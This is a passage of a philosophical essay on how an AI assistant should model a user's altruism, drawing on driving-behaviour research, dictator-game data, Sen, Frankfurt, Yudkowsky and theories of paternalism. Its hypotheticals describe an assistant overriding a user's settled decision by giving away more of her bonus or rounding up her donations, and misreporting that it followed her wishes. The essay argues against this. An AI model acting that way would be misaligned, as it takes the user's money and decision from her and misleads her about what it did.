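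### Estimating other drivers' selfishness

The system in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) estimates a similar coefficient, social value orientation, from how other drivers move in traffic. According to MIT CSAIL's *Predicting people's driving personalities*, self-driving cars of the time treated all humans as acting the same way, which made the cars overly cautious at junctions.

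The system represents a driver's orientation as an angle φ. With r₁ for the driver's own reward and r₂ for the other driver's, the driver maximises

g = cos(φ)·r₁ + sin(φ)·r₂

At 0° only the driver's own reward matters, at 45° both rewards matter equally, and at 90° only the other driver's does. At −45° the driver is competitive and tries to get ahead of the other. Dividing the formula by cos(φ) gives r₁ + tan(φ)·r₂, so tan(φ) corresponds to Russell's caring coefficient. Weights of 0.306 and 0.424 would correspond to angles of about 24° and 36°.

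The researchers first used inverse reinforcement learning to infer reward functions from recorded driving. These can reflect delay, comfort and the distance between cars. For each possible angle, the system then calculates the path a driver with that orientation would take, assuming that every driver responds as well as possible to the others. The closer this path is to the real one, the higher the probability the system assigns to that angle. The estimate helps it predict what the driver will do next.

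The researchers tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. They compared their model with a simpler one in which each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. Setting the simpler model's squared position error at 1, the errors were:

| Model of the drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other cars are moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, all selfish | 0.947 |
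| Same, with the best fixed orientation for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Same, with an orientation updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper reports this as a 25% reduction in error. About 5 points of that come from modelling how the drivers respond to each other, with all of them treated as selfish. The updated orientations reduce the error by about 20% compared with that selfish model.

The angle may not measure a lasting trait. In one merge, the second driver looked selfish after two seconds, more considerate at five seconds while dropping back to leave a gap, and selfish again once the first car was in. The researchers also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them. Since everyone who joins a highway has to merge, the situation probably explains much of this difference. The angle could reflect what a driver needs to do at that moment as well as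 how much the driver cares about others.

In a simulation, when the other car's true angle was 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were affecting each other. It was poor before then and drifted away from the true value afterwards. An assistant can likewise learn little about its user's altruism from choices that require no sacrifice from her or affect nobody else.

In another simulation, a self-driving car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. Two selfish drivers kept going, and a third, altruistic one slowed down to let it through. A car that mistook a selfish driver for the altruistic one might pull out in front of someone who wasn't going to slow down. Schwarting and colleagues set the self-driving car's own orientation separately and suggest that making it considerate may be desirable, but a considerate car would still need to recognise selfish drivers.

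In related work, Buckman and colleagues' *Sharing is Caring* (2019) used social value orientation to decide when self-driving cars should swap places in the queue at an intersection. TU Delft's *Predicting people's driving personality* mentions plans to extend the approach to household robots. A patent on the driving method, also called *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, followed in January 2024, but it isn't evidence that cars on the road use the method. By 2026, Saponara and colleagues were giving social value orientation scores to language models, with the mixed results described earlier.

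### What an accurate average gets wrong

The bonus example shows how much depends on estimating the individual. Replacing GPT-4's average with the real one, and so $424 with $306, saves the team leader $118 if she is close to the average, but many people are not. With a $1,000 bonus, the three most distinctive groups in the experiments would fare as follows:

| What the person would give | Share of people | Error if the assistant gives $306 | Error if it gives $424 |
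|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 34.7% | $306 | $424 |
| $500 | 25.9% | $194 | $76 |
| $1,000 | 8.5% | $694 | $576 |

Using the accurate average reduces the error for people who would give nothing and increases it for people who would give half or everything. Across these three groups, about 69% of people, the average error is $312 with either figure. The correction mainly helps people who would give other amounts, and only if they would give less than $365, the midpoint between the two figures. The shares come from gifts in laboratory games and may differ for real bonuses and familiar colleagues.

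One relevant observation can help much more. Suppose the assistant treats the real distribution as its starting estimate and sees the team leader split a similar sum evenly. Assume that people act according to their type 80% of the time and otherwise behave like one of the other three types, each with equal probability. The probability that she is someone who gives half is then

(0.259 × 0.8) / (0.259 × 0.8 + 0.741 × 0.067) ≈ 0.81

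It was 26% before, and a second even split would raise it to 98%. If the assistant started from GPT-4's mistaken distribution, in which only 15.7% of people give half, the probability would be 69% after one even split and 96% after two. The 80% figure is invented, and real choices are less regular. Still, the example shows that a wrong average matters most when the assistant knows almost nothing about its user, and much less after a few informative choices.

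Russell proposes learning of this kind. His household robots start with a broad idea of what people prefer. A robot in the home of a Green Party member adjusts its expectations about recycling and public transport, then adjusts them again if that member drives a monster truck. In principle, he argues, machines could learn a separate preference model for everyone on Earth. An AI loyal to the team leader would also need to learn her individual preferences, because she asked for her own division, not the average dictator-game participant's.

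### Mistakes, pressure and malice

One objection is that people's choices are not always a good guide to what they want. People make mistakes, give in to pressure and sometimes act out of spite. A machine that treated every choice as a preference would count these choices as preferences too.

Russell's answer is to model how a choice came about. When the Go champion Lee Sedol made a losing move against the program AlphaGo, he wanted to win but failed to find a better move. An official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education cares about their education, and a machine could help him provide it without harming others. If Harriet slaps her daughter in anger and immediately regrets it, Robbie should normally attribute the slap to frustration and poor self-control.

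Such corrections should have to predict other choices by the same person. Otherwise, an assistant could call any small gift a mistake, and there would be no outside check on its corrections. If the team leader gave $100 because she was in a hurry, she should give more when she has time, or add to the gift once she notices the mistake. If she does neither, the assistant has no evidence of a mistake. Choices may not always distinguish a selfish preference from a selfish lapse, but this requirement at least rules out corrections based only on what the assistant finds admirable.

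The same requirement applies to overly generous mistakes. Someone might give $500 because her manager is watching, but $200 in private. An assistant that corrected only selfish choices would drift towards excess generosity, even if each correction looked reasonable.

Malice calls for a different reply, because a spiteful person may intend the harm they do. A defender of accurate models can say that the assistant should recognise the spite and refuse to act on it. If it assumed that everyone meant well, it could unknowingly help its user hurt a rival.

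Ordinary selfishness is different from malice, however. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's response to Russell's book, raises the possibility that what everyone wants is morally wrong, and gives factory farming as an example. An accurate model would include people's indifference to the animals, and loyalty alone would give an assistant no reason to resist that indifference. Anyone who wants the assistant to resist has to openly defend a moral standard beyond the user's preferences. A team leader who keeps most of her own bonus gives the assistant much less reason to invoke such a standard. If her choices suggest she would give $300, on this view the assistant should transfer that amount.

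## The case for modelling people as they would endorse choosing

Suppose the team leader usually gives $300 but wishes she gave more, and on reflection would endorse $400. An assistant that transfers $424 predicts her badly, but it comes much closer to what she would approve of than one that correctly predicts her usual $300. Defenders of the higher figure can admit that she is no kinder than her choices suggest. They argue that an assistant acting for her should follow the balance she would endorse, even where her habits fall short of it.

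In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen explained why people's actual choices can differ from the ones they would endorse. Economists give each person a single preference ordering and use it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe what she does. Sen doubted that one ordering could do all of this, and wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage.

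### Desires about desires, and rankings of rankings

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described how a person can disown a desire that moves her. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. If the person wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on, she has a second-order volition. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on Frankfurt's 1971 paper illustrate this with two addicts who both want to take a drug and want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does, while the other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire does.

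In the bonus case, the team leader wants both to keep the money and to help her colleague. If she wants her concern for the colleague to win and it keeps losing, she is falling short of her own standard, and correcting for this raises the weight she is modelled as placing on others. The correction can also lower that weight, because someone who gives money away because she cannot bear to disappoint people may wish that she could say no. If the team leader is like the wanton, with no view on which desire should win, there is nothing to correct, and an assistant that gave more than $300 on her behalf would be making up a preference she does not have.

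Sen proposes ranking whole preference orderings. Suppose the team leader can keep the entire $1,000 bonus, give $300 or give $500. She would put keeping everything first if she followed her self-interest, $300 first if she followed her usual behaviour, and $500 first if she followed her idea of a fair boss. A ranking of rankings ranks these three orderings by how much she would like each one to govern her choices. The most generous ordering need not rank highest. If she could also give $400 or all $1,000, she might prefer to be someone who favours $400, because she does not want to be a saint.

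Sen also separated sympathy, where another person's fortunes affect one's own well-being, from commitment, where one acts on a principle without being any better off for it. The weight on others describes choices, whatever their motive, so it can reflect either one. A team leader who came to act on a commitment to fair pay would have a higher weight, even if her colleague's good fortune gave her no more pleasure than before. Her ranking of rankings may express what she wants to be like, or a moral code that she knows well but does not hold, so the standard may not be her own.

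### Impartial and laundered preferences

Harsanyi, whose principle of preference autonomy Russell adopts, distinguished a person's subjective preferences from her ethical preferences. Subjective preferences include her self-interest and her attachments. Ethical preferences are those she has when she makes herself take an impartial view. One way to take such a view is to imagine an equal chance of being any of the people affected. If the team leader had an even chance of being herself or the colleague, and money were worth the same to both, she would choose the gift g that maximises

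½·ln(1 − g) + ½·ln(g)

This is the logarithmic formula with a = ½, so the best gift is half, or $500. The correction raises the weight of anyone who gives less than half and lowers the weight of anyone who gives more.

An impartial observer's answer is the same for everyone, so it reveals little about the trade-off a particular person would endorse. The team leader may agree that an impartial observer would want $500 and still endorse giving $400, because she thinks it is acceptable for people to favour themselves a little. The $500 figure is her own standard only if she wants the impartial view to decide how much she should give.

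Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences, which Russell borrows for his "thumb on the scales", is a narrower correction. It sets negative caring coefficients to zero, so it treats a spiteful person as purely selfish and leaves ordinary selfishness unchanged. Excluding envy as well would correct more. In the earlier example, ignoring Alice's concern for her rank raised her gift from $200 to $333.

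If the calculation leaves out a contented sadist's desire to hurt people, the designer is setting the standard, because the sadist herself doesn't reject that desire. But sometimes the person agrees with the designer that a desire shouldn't count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* describes a woman who wants a co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. An assistant that ignored this desire would be following her own judgement.

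"Laundering" preferences, a phrase associated with the political theorist Robert Goodin, means removing their defects before counting them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes laundered preferences as ones corrected for biases. It also discusses repairing revealed preferences by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by adding people's preferences about their own preferences. It objects that every such repair relies on a value judgement from outside the preferences, for instance about what counts as full information.

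The objection applies directly to altruism, because the effect of laundering preferences depends on which influences the launderer chooses to remove. Haste and temptation may hide generosity, while guilt and an audience may inflate it. Removing the effects of the team leader's haste follows her own standard if she regards the haste as a defect, but follows the launderer's standard if only the launderer does.

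### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the most ambitious correction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. He proposes that a future superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds better self-control to the list, which would remove some selfish lapses.

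The method can increase concern for another person, as one of Yudkowsky's examples shows. Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, using a belief that Fred already holds to make the correction.

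This approach does not guarantee more altruism, however, and Yudkowsky refuses to add a guarantee. He considers a version that would extrapolate people's compassion without their hatred, but replies that the judgement in favour of compassion itself came from a human mind, so an accurate extrapolation should find it there. He accepts that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to care about being nice, and that the other 80% might then make rules to suit themselves. He thinks adjusting the procedure to ensure the "right" result would defeat its purpose.

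Yudkowsky would still let the programmers shut the system down if the result were terrible and start again from a different basis, for example an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism. But he would allow them only about three attempts, because trying many starting points until one gave an answer they liked would amount to choosing the answer themselves. The best-known proposal to idealise human preferences therefore gives little support to building a bonus for altruism into an AI from the start.

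Yudkowsky sets much tighter limits for ordinary help between people. He measures the "distance" of an extrapolation of someone's wishes by how hard it would be to explain to that person. The person would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation once someone explained it, would need a long education before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He argues that human helpers should stay at short distance because they extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept their decision.

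An assistant that divides a bonus resembles a human helper more than a superintelligence. Under this rule, it could give $400 if the team leader would readily agree once reminded that she wants to share more, but it could not give $500 on the grounds that a year of studying moral philosophy would persuade her.

### The person's own ideal and a moral ideal

Two assistants could each give away $500 of the team leader's bonus. The first has evidence that she would approve of an even split if she thought about it, and the second applies a moral theory that counts everyone's gains equally. If both then learn that she would, on reflection, approve of giving away $350, the first has to lower its figure to $350 because it was inferring the trade-off she would endorse. The second can stay at $500 because its figure was not an inference about her.

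The conditions under which we imagine someone reflecting can also build in a moral ideal. Carlsmith describes a man about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. The man knows that donating the same amount to the Against Malaria Foundation would be expected to save several lives, and he would donate if he imagined those lives vividly. He has made no factual mistake, so the extra altruism comes from the vivid imagining.

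Carlsmith asks why vivid imagination or empathy should count as part of an ideal state, and why people should judge in "a cool hour" instead of a hot one. He argues that facts about the world don't answer these questions. If the man wants to decide with those lives clearly in mind, the donation reflects his own ideal. Otherwise, whoever decided that he should imagine them vividly has added their own concern for strangers. To reflect even-handedly, he would at least have to imagine playing the piano just as vividly.

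An assistant can still follow a moral standard openly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. Such a standard could require an assistant to be more considerate of third parties than its user is. This would be a rule for the assistant's conduct rather than an estimate of how much the user cares about others, and people could criticise it as paternalistic or defend it as decent.

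### When an overestimate counts as idealisation

An estimate above the weight someone shows in her choices is an idealisation only if it meets three conditions:

1. She would endorse the higher weight, after reflection under conditions that she accepts.
2. The estimate moves with what she would endorse. If she acted as she does now but would endorse a different weight, the estimate would be different too.
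3. The estimate serves to make a choice for her, not to forecast what she will do.

Without the first condition, the higher number would reflect someone else's standard instead of hers. The second rules out estimates that are right only by luck. The third is needed because a forecast is accurate only if it matches what she actually does, even if she would sincerely have approved of a larger gift.

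An assistant could meet all three. Suppose it has read messages in which the team leader regrets how little she shared last year and resolves to do better. It raises its figure for her bonus from $300 to $400 only because of those messages. If asked what she will give when left to herself, it still answers $300. It therefore keeps separate numbers for two of the jobs that Sen thought a single ordering could not do.

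Compare an assistant with a uniform upward bias, which adds $100 to whatever gift its user's past choices imply. Consider three users who behave identically:

| User | Usually gives | Would endorse giving | Assistant gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader who wants to share more | $300 | $400 | $400 |
| Someone content with her habits | $300 | $300 | $400 |
| Someone who thinks she gives too much | $300 | $200 | $400 |

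The assistant gives the right amount for the team leader only by coincidence, because it would have given $400 if she had been either of the others. It therefore fails the second condition.

The comparison has to hold behaviour fixed, because otherwise the failure could go unnoticed. People who give more probably also endorse giving more, so across users with different habits, the biased figures would rise and fall with the endorsed ones even though the assistant has no information about what anyone endorses.

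A uniform bias can still be a better guess than none. Let d be the amount by which a user's endorsed gift exceeds her usual one, and k the amount the assistant adds. The assistant's error is k − d, whereas with no addition it would be −d. Averaged over users, the addition changes the squared error by

mean((k − d)²) − mean(d²) = k² − 2k·mean(d) = k·(k − 2·mean(d))

So a positive k reduces the error whenever it is less than twice the average of d. For the three users in the table, d is $100, $0 and −$100, with an average of zero, so adding $100 makes the estimates worse overall. If evidence showed that people on average endorsed giving $100 more than they do, adding $100 would be the best uniform correction. The remaining average squared error would be the variance of d, which comes from differences between users and can't be reduced by any uniform addition.

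A designer with good evidence about the average could defend such an addition as a default for users the assistant knows nothing about. The default would be an inference about people in general, so evidence about a particular user should override it. A bias that training happened to produce lacks this justification, because nobody set its size according to what people endorse.

GPT-4's overestimate in the dictator games is even further from idealisation. It was a forecast, so it fails the third condition, and the prompts gave GPT-4 no information about what people would endorse. An assistant that used these numbers to act for someone would meet the third condition, but would still have to show that the numbers met the other two.

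### Whether there is a single idealised self

The test assumes that there is a fact about what the team leader would endorse on reflection. Philosophers including David Sobel and Connie Rosati have challenged accounts that define a person's good by what a fully informed version of her would want. Carlsmith challenges the similar view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. An assistant needs much less than a complete theory of value, but it still faces some of the same difficulties.

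People may reach different values depending on how they reflect. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist discovers that it would convert him too. He might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes. It is unclear whether his ideal reflection includes reading it. The same question arises for a film that makes its viewers give away half their income. Even if someone eventually reads every book, the order could affect the values she ends up with.

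One reply is that most ways of thinking longer and learning more may lead to about the same balance. Carlsmith treats this as a possibility but does not argue that it is true. He also considers a more modest reply that tolerates some disagreement. Even if a person's possible idealised selves differ, most of them may reject some of the same choices.

For the bonus, this means the direction of a correction can be clear when its size is not. Suppose that several reasonable routes would lead the team leader to endorse $350, $400 and $450. No single figure is correct, but all of them imply that $300 is too little. If the routes led to $200, $300 and $450, they would not agree even on that. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread". When there is too much of it, he wants an inexperienced AI to leave the problem open and call a programmer instead of guessing. An assistant dividing a bonus can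 likewise ask its user when the spread is too large.

An idealised self may also be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see why the person should defer to it. Carlsmith argues that having full information would require a mind far larger than a human one. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and he cannot explain its appeal to the actual Joe, who would be happier to create a world of puppies.

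This counts heavily against full information as a standard, but much less against a week's thought or a look through one's old messages. Carlsmith puts a lot of trust in an imagined "ghost" version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but is not much cleverer than he is, partly because he can picture it. A reader replying below his essay suggests idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, but concedes that even simple steps involve value judgements. Yudkowsky's short-distance rule similarly keeps extrapolation close to the actual person.

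Someone also has to decide what counts as good reflection. If designers decide, they may import their own values. Relying on the team leader's present views is also a problem, because they may conflict or be mistaken. Relying on her idealised views makes the definition circular, because identifying them already requires an account of how to idealise her. Her approval after the process is not enough either because, as Carlsmith points out, someone could brainwash a person into approving of the brainwashing. The first condition therefore refers to reflection that she accepts now. Edelman and colleagues likewise want models of people's values to separate changes that people would endorse from drift caused by pressure or manipulation.

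Carlsmith raises a related problem for Frankfurt's idea by asking why a desire about one's desires should override the desires it concerns, since both are only desires. The team leader's wish to be more generous and her wish to keep $700 are both her own. Letting the higher-order wish always override the other would need further argument, but the endorsed trade-off does not, because it already takes both wishes into account. She may wish she were the kind of person who gives $500 and still endorse giving $400 after considering what the money would do for her family.

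Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are best treated as possible advisers, and that a person can decide how far to defer to each of them. On this view, the team leader's considered answer has more authority than any estimate of what she would endorse. Her answer also provides part of the outside check that claims about endorsement seemed to lack. If the assistant proposes $400, reminds her of what she wrote last year, and she still chooses $300, her choice is evidence against its estimate. By Yudkowsky's rule for friends, the assistant should then transfer the $300, even if a defender of the $400 calls her answer another lapse.

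## The case against putting ideal altruism in place of actual altruism

Suppose the team leader has thought it over and decided to give the colleague $300, and the assistant transfers $400 anyway. The strongest complaint is that the money was the leader's to divide, and the assistant replaced her judgement with someone else's. This holds even though the colleague is better off, and even if $400 is the morally better gift and the people who built the assistant meant well. The same complaint applies if the assistant never asked her and relied on a model that overstates her generosity.

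### Whether "paternalism" is the right word

The usual definition of paternalism fits such an assistant badly, though critics would probably call it paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it lacks her consent, and it is done only because the actor believes it will improve her welfare or promote her "interests, values, or good". Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard case. But the extra $100 goes to the colleague, so if the assistant's developer added it to help colleagues, the third condition isn't met.

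Including "values" in that condition has an odd result. If an assistant gives $400 because the team leader would endorse that amount on reflection, it is promoting her values, so it can count as paternalistic even though someone else gets the money. It does not count as paternalistic if it gives $400 because its developer finds $300 stingy, although this departs further from what she wants.

Dworkin also describes moral paternalism, which interferes with people for the sake of their moral well-being. It may aim to improve someone's character so that her life goes better, or to make her a better person even if her life goes no better. A developer who wanted to make users more generous would be a moral paternalist, but a transfer made without the team leader's knowledge does little to train her in generosity, because she does nothing. Dworkin distinguishes moral paternalism from legal moralism,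 the view that the law may prohibit conduct simply because it is wrong. A developer who thinks it wrong to keep $700, and builds the assistant to prevent it, is closer to moralism than to paternalism.

The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave a wider account of paternalism in a 2000 essay on unfair contracts. On her view, it is paternalistic to substitute one's own judgement for another person's, in the belief that it is better, in a matter that is legitimately hers to decide, even if the aim is not her own good. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, quotes Shiffrin as calling this an "intrusion into and insult to" the person's range of agency. He builds on her account but keeps the requirement that the paternalist is trying to benefit the person.

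*Identity Threat* gives an example of substitution in Shiffrin's sense. Tina thinks Ursula is bad at choosing where to study, so she steers Ursula's choice. Ursula may admit that Tina knows more about education without accepting that this entitles Tina to steer a decision that mainly concerns Ursula. The team leader could likewise admit that the developer has thought harder about ethics than she has, without accepting that the developer may divide her bonus. Her gift also concerns the colleague, so her claim to decide depends largely on the money being hers. If she had promised him $400, she would no longer be free to keep the last $100.

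If she has not consented to the higher gift, the two accounts treat the possible reasons for it as follows:

| Why the assistant gives $400 instead of $300 | Dworkin's definition | Shiffrin's account |
|---|---|---|
| The developer thinks generous people are happier | Paternalism | Covered |
| The developer wants to make her a better person | Moral paternalism | Covered |
| The developer thinks she would endorse $400 on reflection | Paternalism, since it promotes her values | Covered, if the developer trusts its own judgement over hers |
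| The developer thinks the colleague should get more | Not paternalism | Covered |
| Training happened to bias the estimate upwards | Not paternalism | Doubtful, since nobody judged $400 to be better |
| She had promised the colleague $400 | Not paternalism | Not covered |

It is unclear whether the accidental bias is paternalistic. Cholbi allows that paternalism, like cruelty, can be unintentional, since people may not realise that their acts rest on a low opinion of someone else's judgement. An accidental bias may not rest on any such opinion. But a developer who discovers the bias and keeps it because it makes users look kinder has formed a low opinion of users' judgement.

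Dworkin calls a paternalist "weak" if they correct only the means people choose, and "strong" if they also correct people's ends. Suppose the team leader gives $300 because she wrongly believes that her colleague has already had a bonus. Correcting that belief helps her do what she wants, whereas raising the weight she puts on him changes what she wants. Cholbi argues that strong paternalism is generally more objectionable. In his view, paternalism is worse the more mistrust it shows and the more central the affected part of a person's reasoning is to their identity. How much someone cares about others is a large part of who they are, so changing it needs a better justification than correcting a factual mistake. Cholbi accepts that a large enough benefit could outweigh the objection, but an extra $100 for a colleague is not obviously large enough.

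### Looking for a more generous inner self

A defender of the higher figure may say that it replaces nothing, because $400 is what the team leader really wants and $300 is a distortion. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this way of thinking in economics. Economists who practise "preference purification" treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that these economists picture a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists attribute every departure from rational choice to the shell, but never explain how the agent inside is supposed to reason.

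People's choices often vary with details that don't affect their interests. In one experiment the paper describes, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. In another, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon. These choices seem inconsistent, but we can't tell from that whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

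To see whether better reasoning would settle such questions, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like an ordinary man called Joe but has perfect information, perfect self-control, and unlimited attention and intelligence. Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but may find that nothing he knows makes either one better overall. He still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent item, and can follow it without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. If someone insists that he must have a fixed ranking, he can make one up, but it would not be a ranking that Joe already had.

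Infante and colleagues do not apply this argument to altruism. They focus on measuring people's own welfare and explicitly exclude nudges (changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open) that serve other purposes, such as reducing litter. But much of the argument carries over. Altruistic choices in the all-or-nothing dictator games depended heavily on a single verb, and it is hard to see how better reasoning would show which verb brings out people's true generosity. If the team leader's reasons do not determine whether $300 or $400 is better, a perfectly rational version of her could also give different amounts depending on the wording.

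Altruism may be harder to correct than self-interested choice. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as a household paying more than it needs to for the same energy. A donor makes a similar mistake by using a website that takes a 10% fee when another takes none. But these mistakes concern how much of a gift reaches its recipient, not how large the gift should be. If the team leader gives $400 instead of $300, her colleague gains $100 and she loses $100. A moral theory could rank the two gifts, but she might not share its standard.

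Purification in welfare economics was also designed for a different purpose, which is to judge a person's own welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends it, treats preferences as a good guide to someone's welfare when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. Someone purifying the team leader's preferences to judge her welfare would therefore have reason to leave out her concern for her colleague, not increase it.

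The critique allows some corrections. Hausman replied that purification does not require an inner rational agent, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. If the team leader has written that she regrets giving too little, an assistant can see that her habits conflict with her own judgement without a theory of a hidden self. The critique is much stronger against an assistant that infers the higher figure from a general idea of what a rational or decent person would want.

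Someone who acts for another person still needs a definite answer, and Infante and colleagues suggest "regularisation" as a way to reach one. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers conflict could build a consistent model of the patient's preferences, as long as she does not claim that the patient held those preferences all along. An assistant with equally good evidence for $300 and $400 could likewise use $350 as a working figure. Regularisation would not justify transferring $500 if nothing the team leader had said or done supported that amount.

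### Room to favour oneself

People may not be obliged to live up to even a correct moral ideal. Many people think it is permissible to spend money on a holiday or their children's music lessons even when strangers need it more. If they are right, a gift can fall short of the ideal without needing correction.

Suppose the team leader is morally permitted to count her own gains up to three times as much as her colleague's. The smallest weight she may put on his gains is then 0.25. Under the logarithmic formula, the share she gives equals that weight, so the smallest gift she may make is $250. Giving $500, the impartial ideal from the previous section, would be admirable, but $300 is also acceptable. An assistant that moves her from $300 to $500 takes away a choice she was morally permitted to make.

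The factor of three is invented, and a strict utilitarian would deny the permission by setting the factor to one. But if the permission exists, it also limits how far an assistant could correct someone who gives too little. If the team leader gave nothing, this standard would support raising her gift to $250, not to $500. Under the permission, the colleague could still ask for more, and the assistant could still argue for an even split.

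### Gifts that nobody chose

If the team leader would give $300 and the assistant adds $100, the colleague receives $400, but only $300 of it is a gift from her, and the rest is more like a tax. He will probably thank her for all of it and conclude that she values him more than she does. If she divides the money herself next year and gives him $300, he may wonder what he did wrong. If the assistant reports that it divided the money as she would have, it misleads her too.

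Dworkin makes a related point about nudges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He says it is usually good that people act because they recognise the reasons for an action, and do not merely happen to do what those reasons support. In one experiment he describes, a painting of eyes above an office coffee machine increased workers' payments for their coffee. Most of the workers questioned had not noticed the painting or did not connect it with paying. They at least made the payments themselves, whereas an assistant that inflates gifts increases giving without its user doing anything.

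This argument is stronger for bonuses and birthday presents than for anonymous donations, where the effect of the money matters more than the relationship. A mosquito net protects a child just as well if an assistant inflated the donation that paid for it. Someone who cares only about outcomes would object to the deception and its consequences, but not to the donor's lack of choice in itself.

### Whose ideal the assistant follows

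Someone also has to decide how generous the ideal person is. If the user does not, the standard may come from the developer or from the people who rate a model's answers during training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training methods that pool many people's preferences confuse judgements about a particular norm with what people want all things considered. A rater who prefers an answer that splits money evenly may mean only that it is fairer, and she might still object if an assistant gave away half of her own bonus.

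Written instructions do not solve this problem. Edelman and colleagues, including the philosopher Iason Gabriel, want AI to support what people value without imposing a single vision of human flourishing. They criticise approaches that put values into text, such as developers' constitutions and specifications for models, because these rely on the model to interpret the words. For example, an instruction to be considerate does not settle whether $300 is considerate enough.

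Asking users does not entirely keep out the designer's values. Edelman and colleagues point out that nobody can ask about every trade-off, so the choice of questions reflects ideas about what matters. But asking lets users give answers the designer did not expect, whereas they cannot object to a bias they do not know about.

People who share an ideal may also fail to notice that they are imposing it. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum (2015), which Dworkin cites, people on the left in almost every case supported a nudge when the example served a liberal agenda and opposed it when the example was conservative, while people on the right did the opposite. Developers who all admire generosity might similarly see an upward bias in estimates of people's altruism as good manners. A friend with strong views about giving influences a few people, but one model may divide money for millions and so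 replace their many different standards with one.

### Unavoidable defaults and selfish models

One reply is that no default is neutral. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised nudges, argue that a cafeteria has to display some food more prominently, so its director may as well choose what is best for the customers. An assistant likewise has to transfer some amount. But their argument assumes customers have no firm preferences before they see the counter, whereas the team leader has a history of choices and can answer questions. Sunstein and Thaler also say that nudges should serve people's own ends.

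The reply works better for a new user with no history, since any starting figure favours either her or the recipient. The amount people usually give at least has evidence behind it, and the assistant can tell her that it is using that amount. But disclosure may not protect her much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default remained just as effective when the researchers told people it had been chosen because defaults usually work.

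A second reply rightly points out that a model that is too selfish also replaces the user's values. An assistant that gives $200 on behalf of someone who would give $300 does this, and GPT-5.4's readiness to stop in the centipede game suggests that newer models can err in this direction. The objection therefore applies to errors in both directions and does not support a selfish default. An overly generous gift is harder to correct, because the team leader can add to a gift that was too small but would find it awkward to ask for $100 back, although a colleague who gets too little may never find out.

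### Consent and rounded-up donations

Getting the user's consent addresses more of the complaint than either of these replies does. Suppose an assistant handles a user's donations to a food bank. In one month she asks it to give $12, $23, $37 and $58, a total of $130. The assistant rounds each donation up to the next $10, so the food bank receives $150. At that rate, she pays $240 a year more than she chose to.

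Suppose first that she does not know about the rounding. The food bank benefits from it, so Dworkin's definition covers it only if the developer did it for her sake. Shiffrin's account covers it if the developer thought it knew better than she did how much she should give. Many people would simply call it taking her money. The rounding also makes the evidence about her preferences less reliable. If the assistant treated the higher total as her own habit and added another 15% each year, her donations would double in five years without her deciding to give more.

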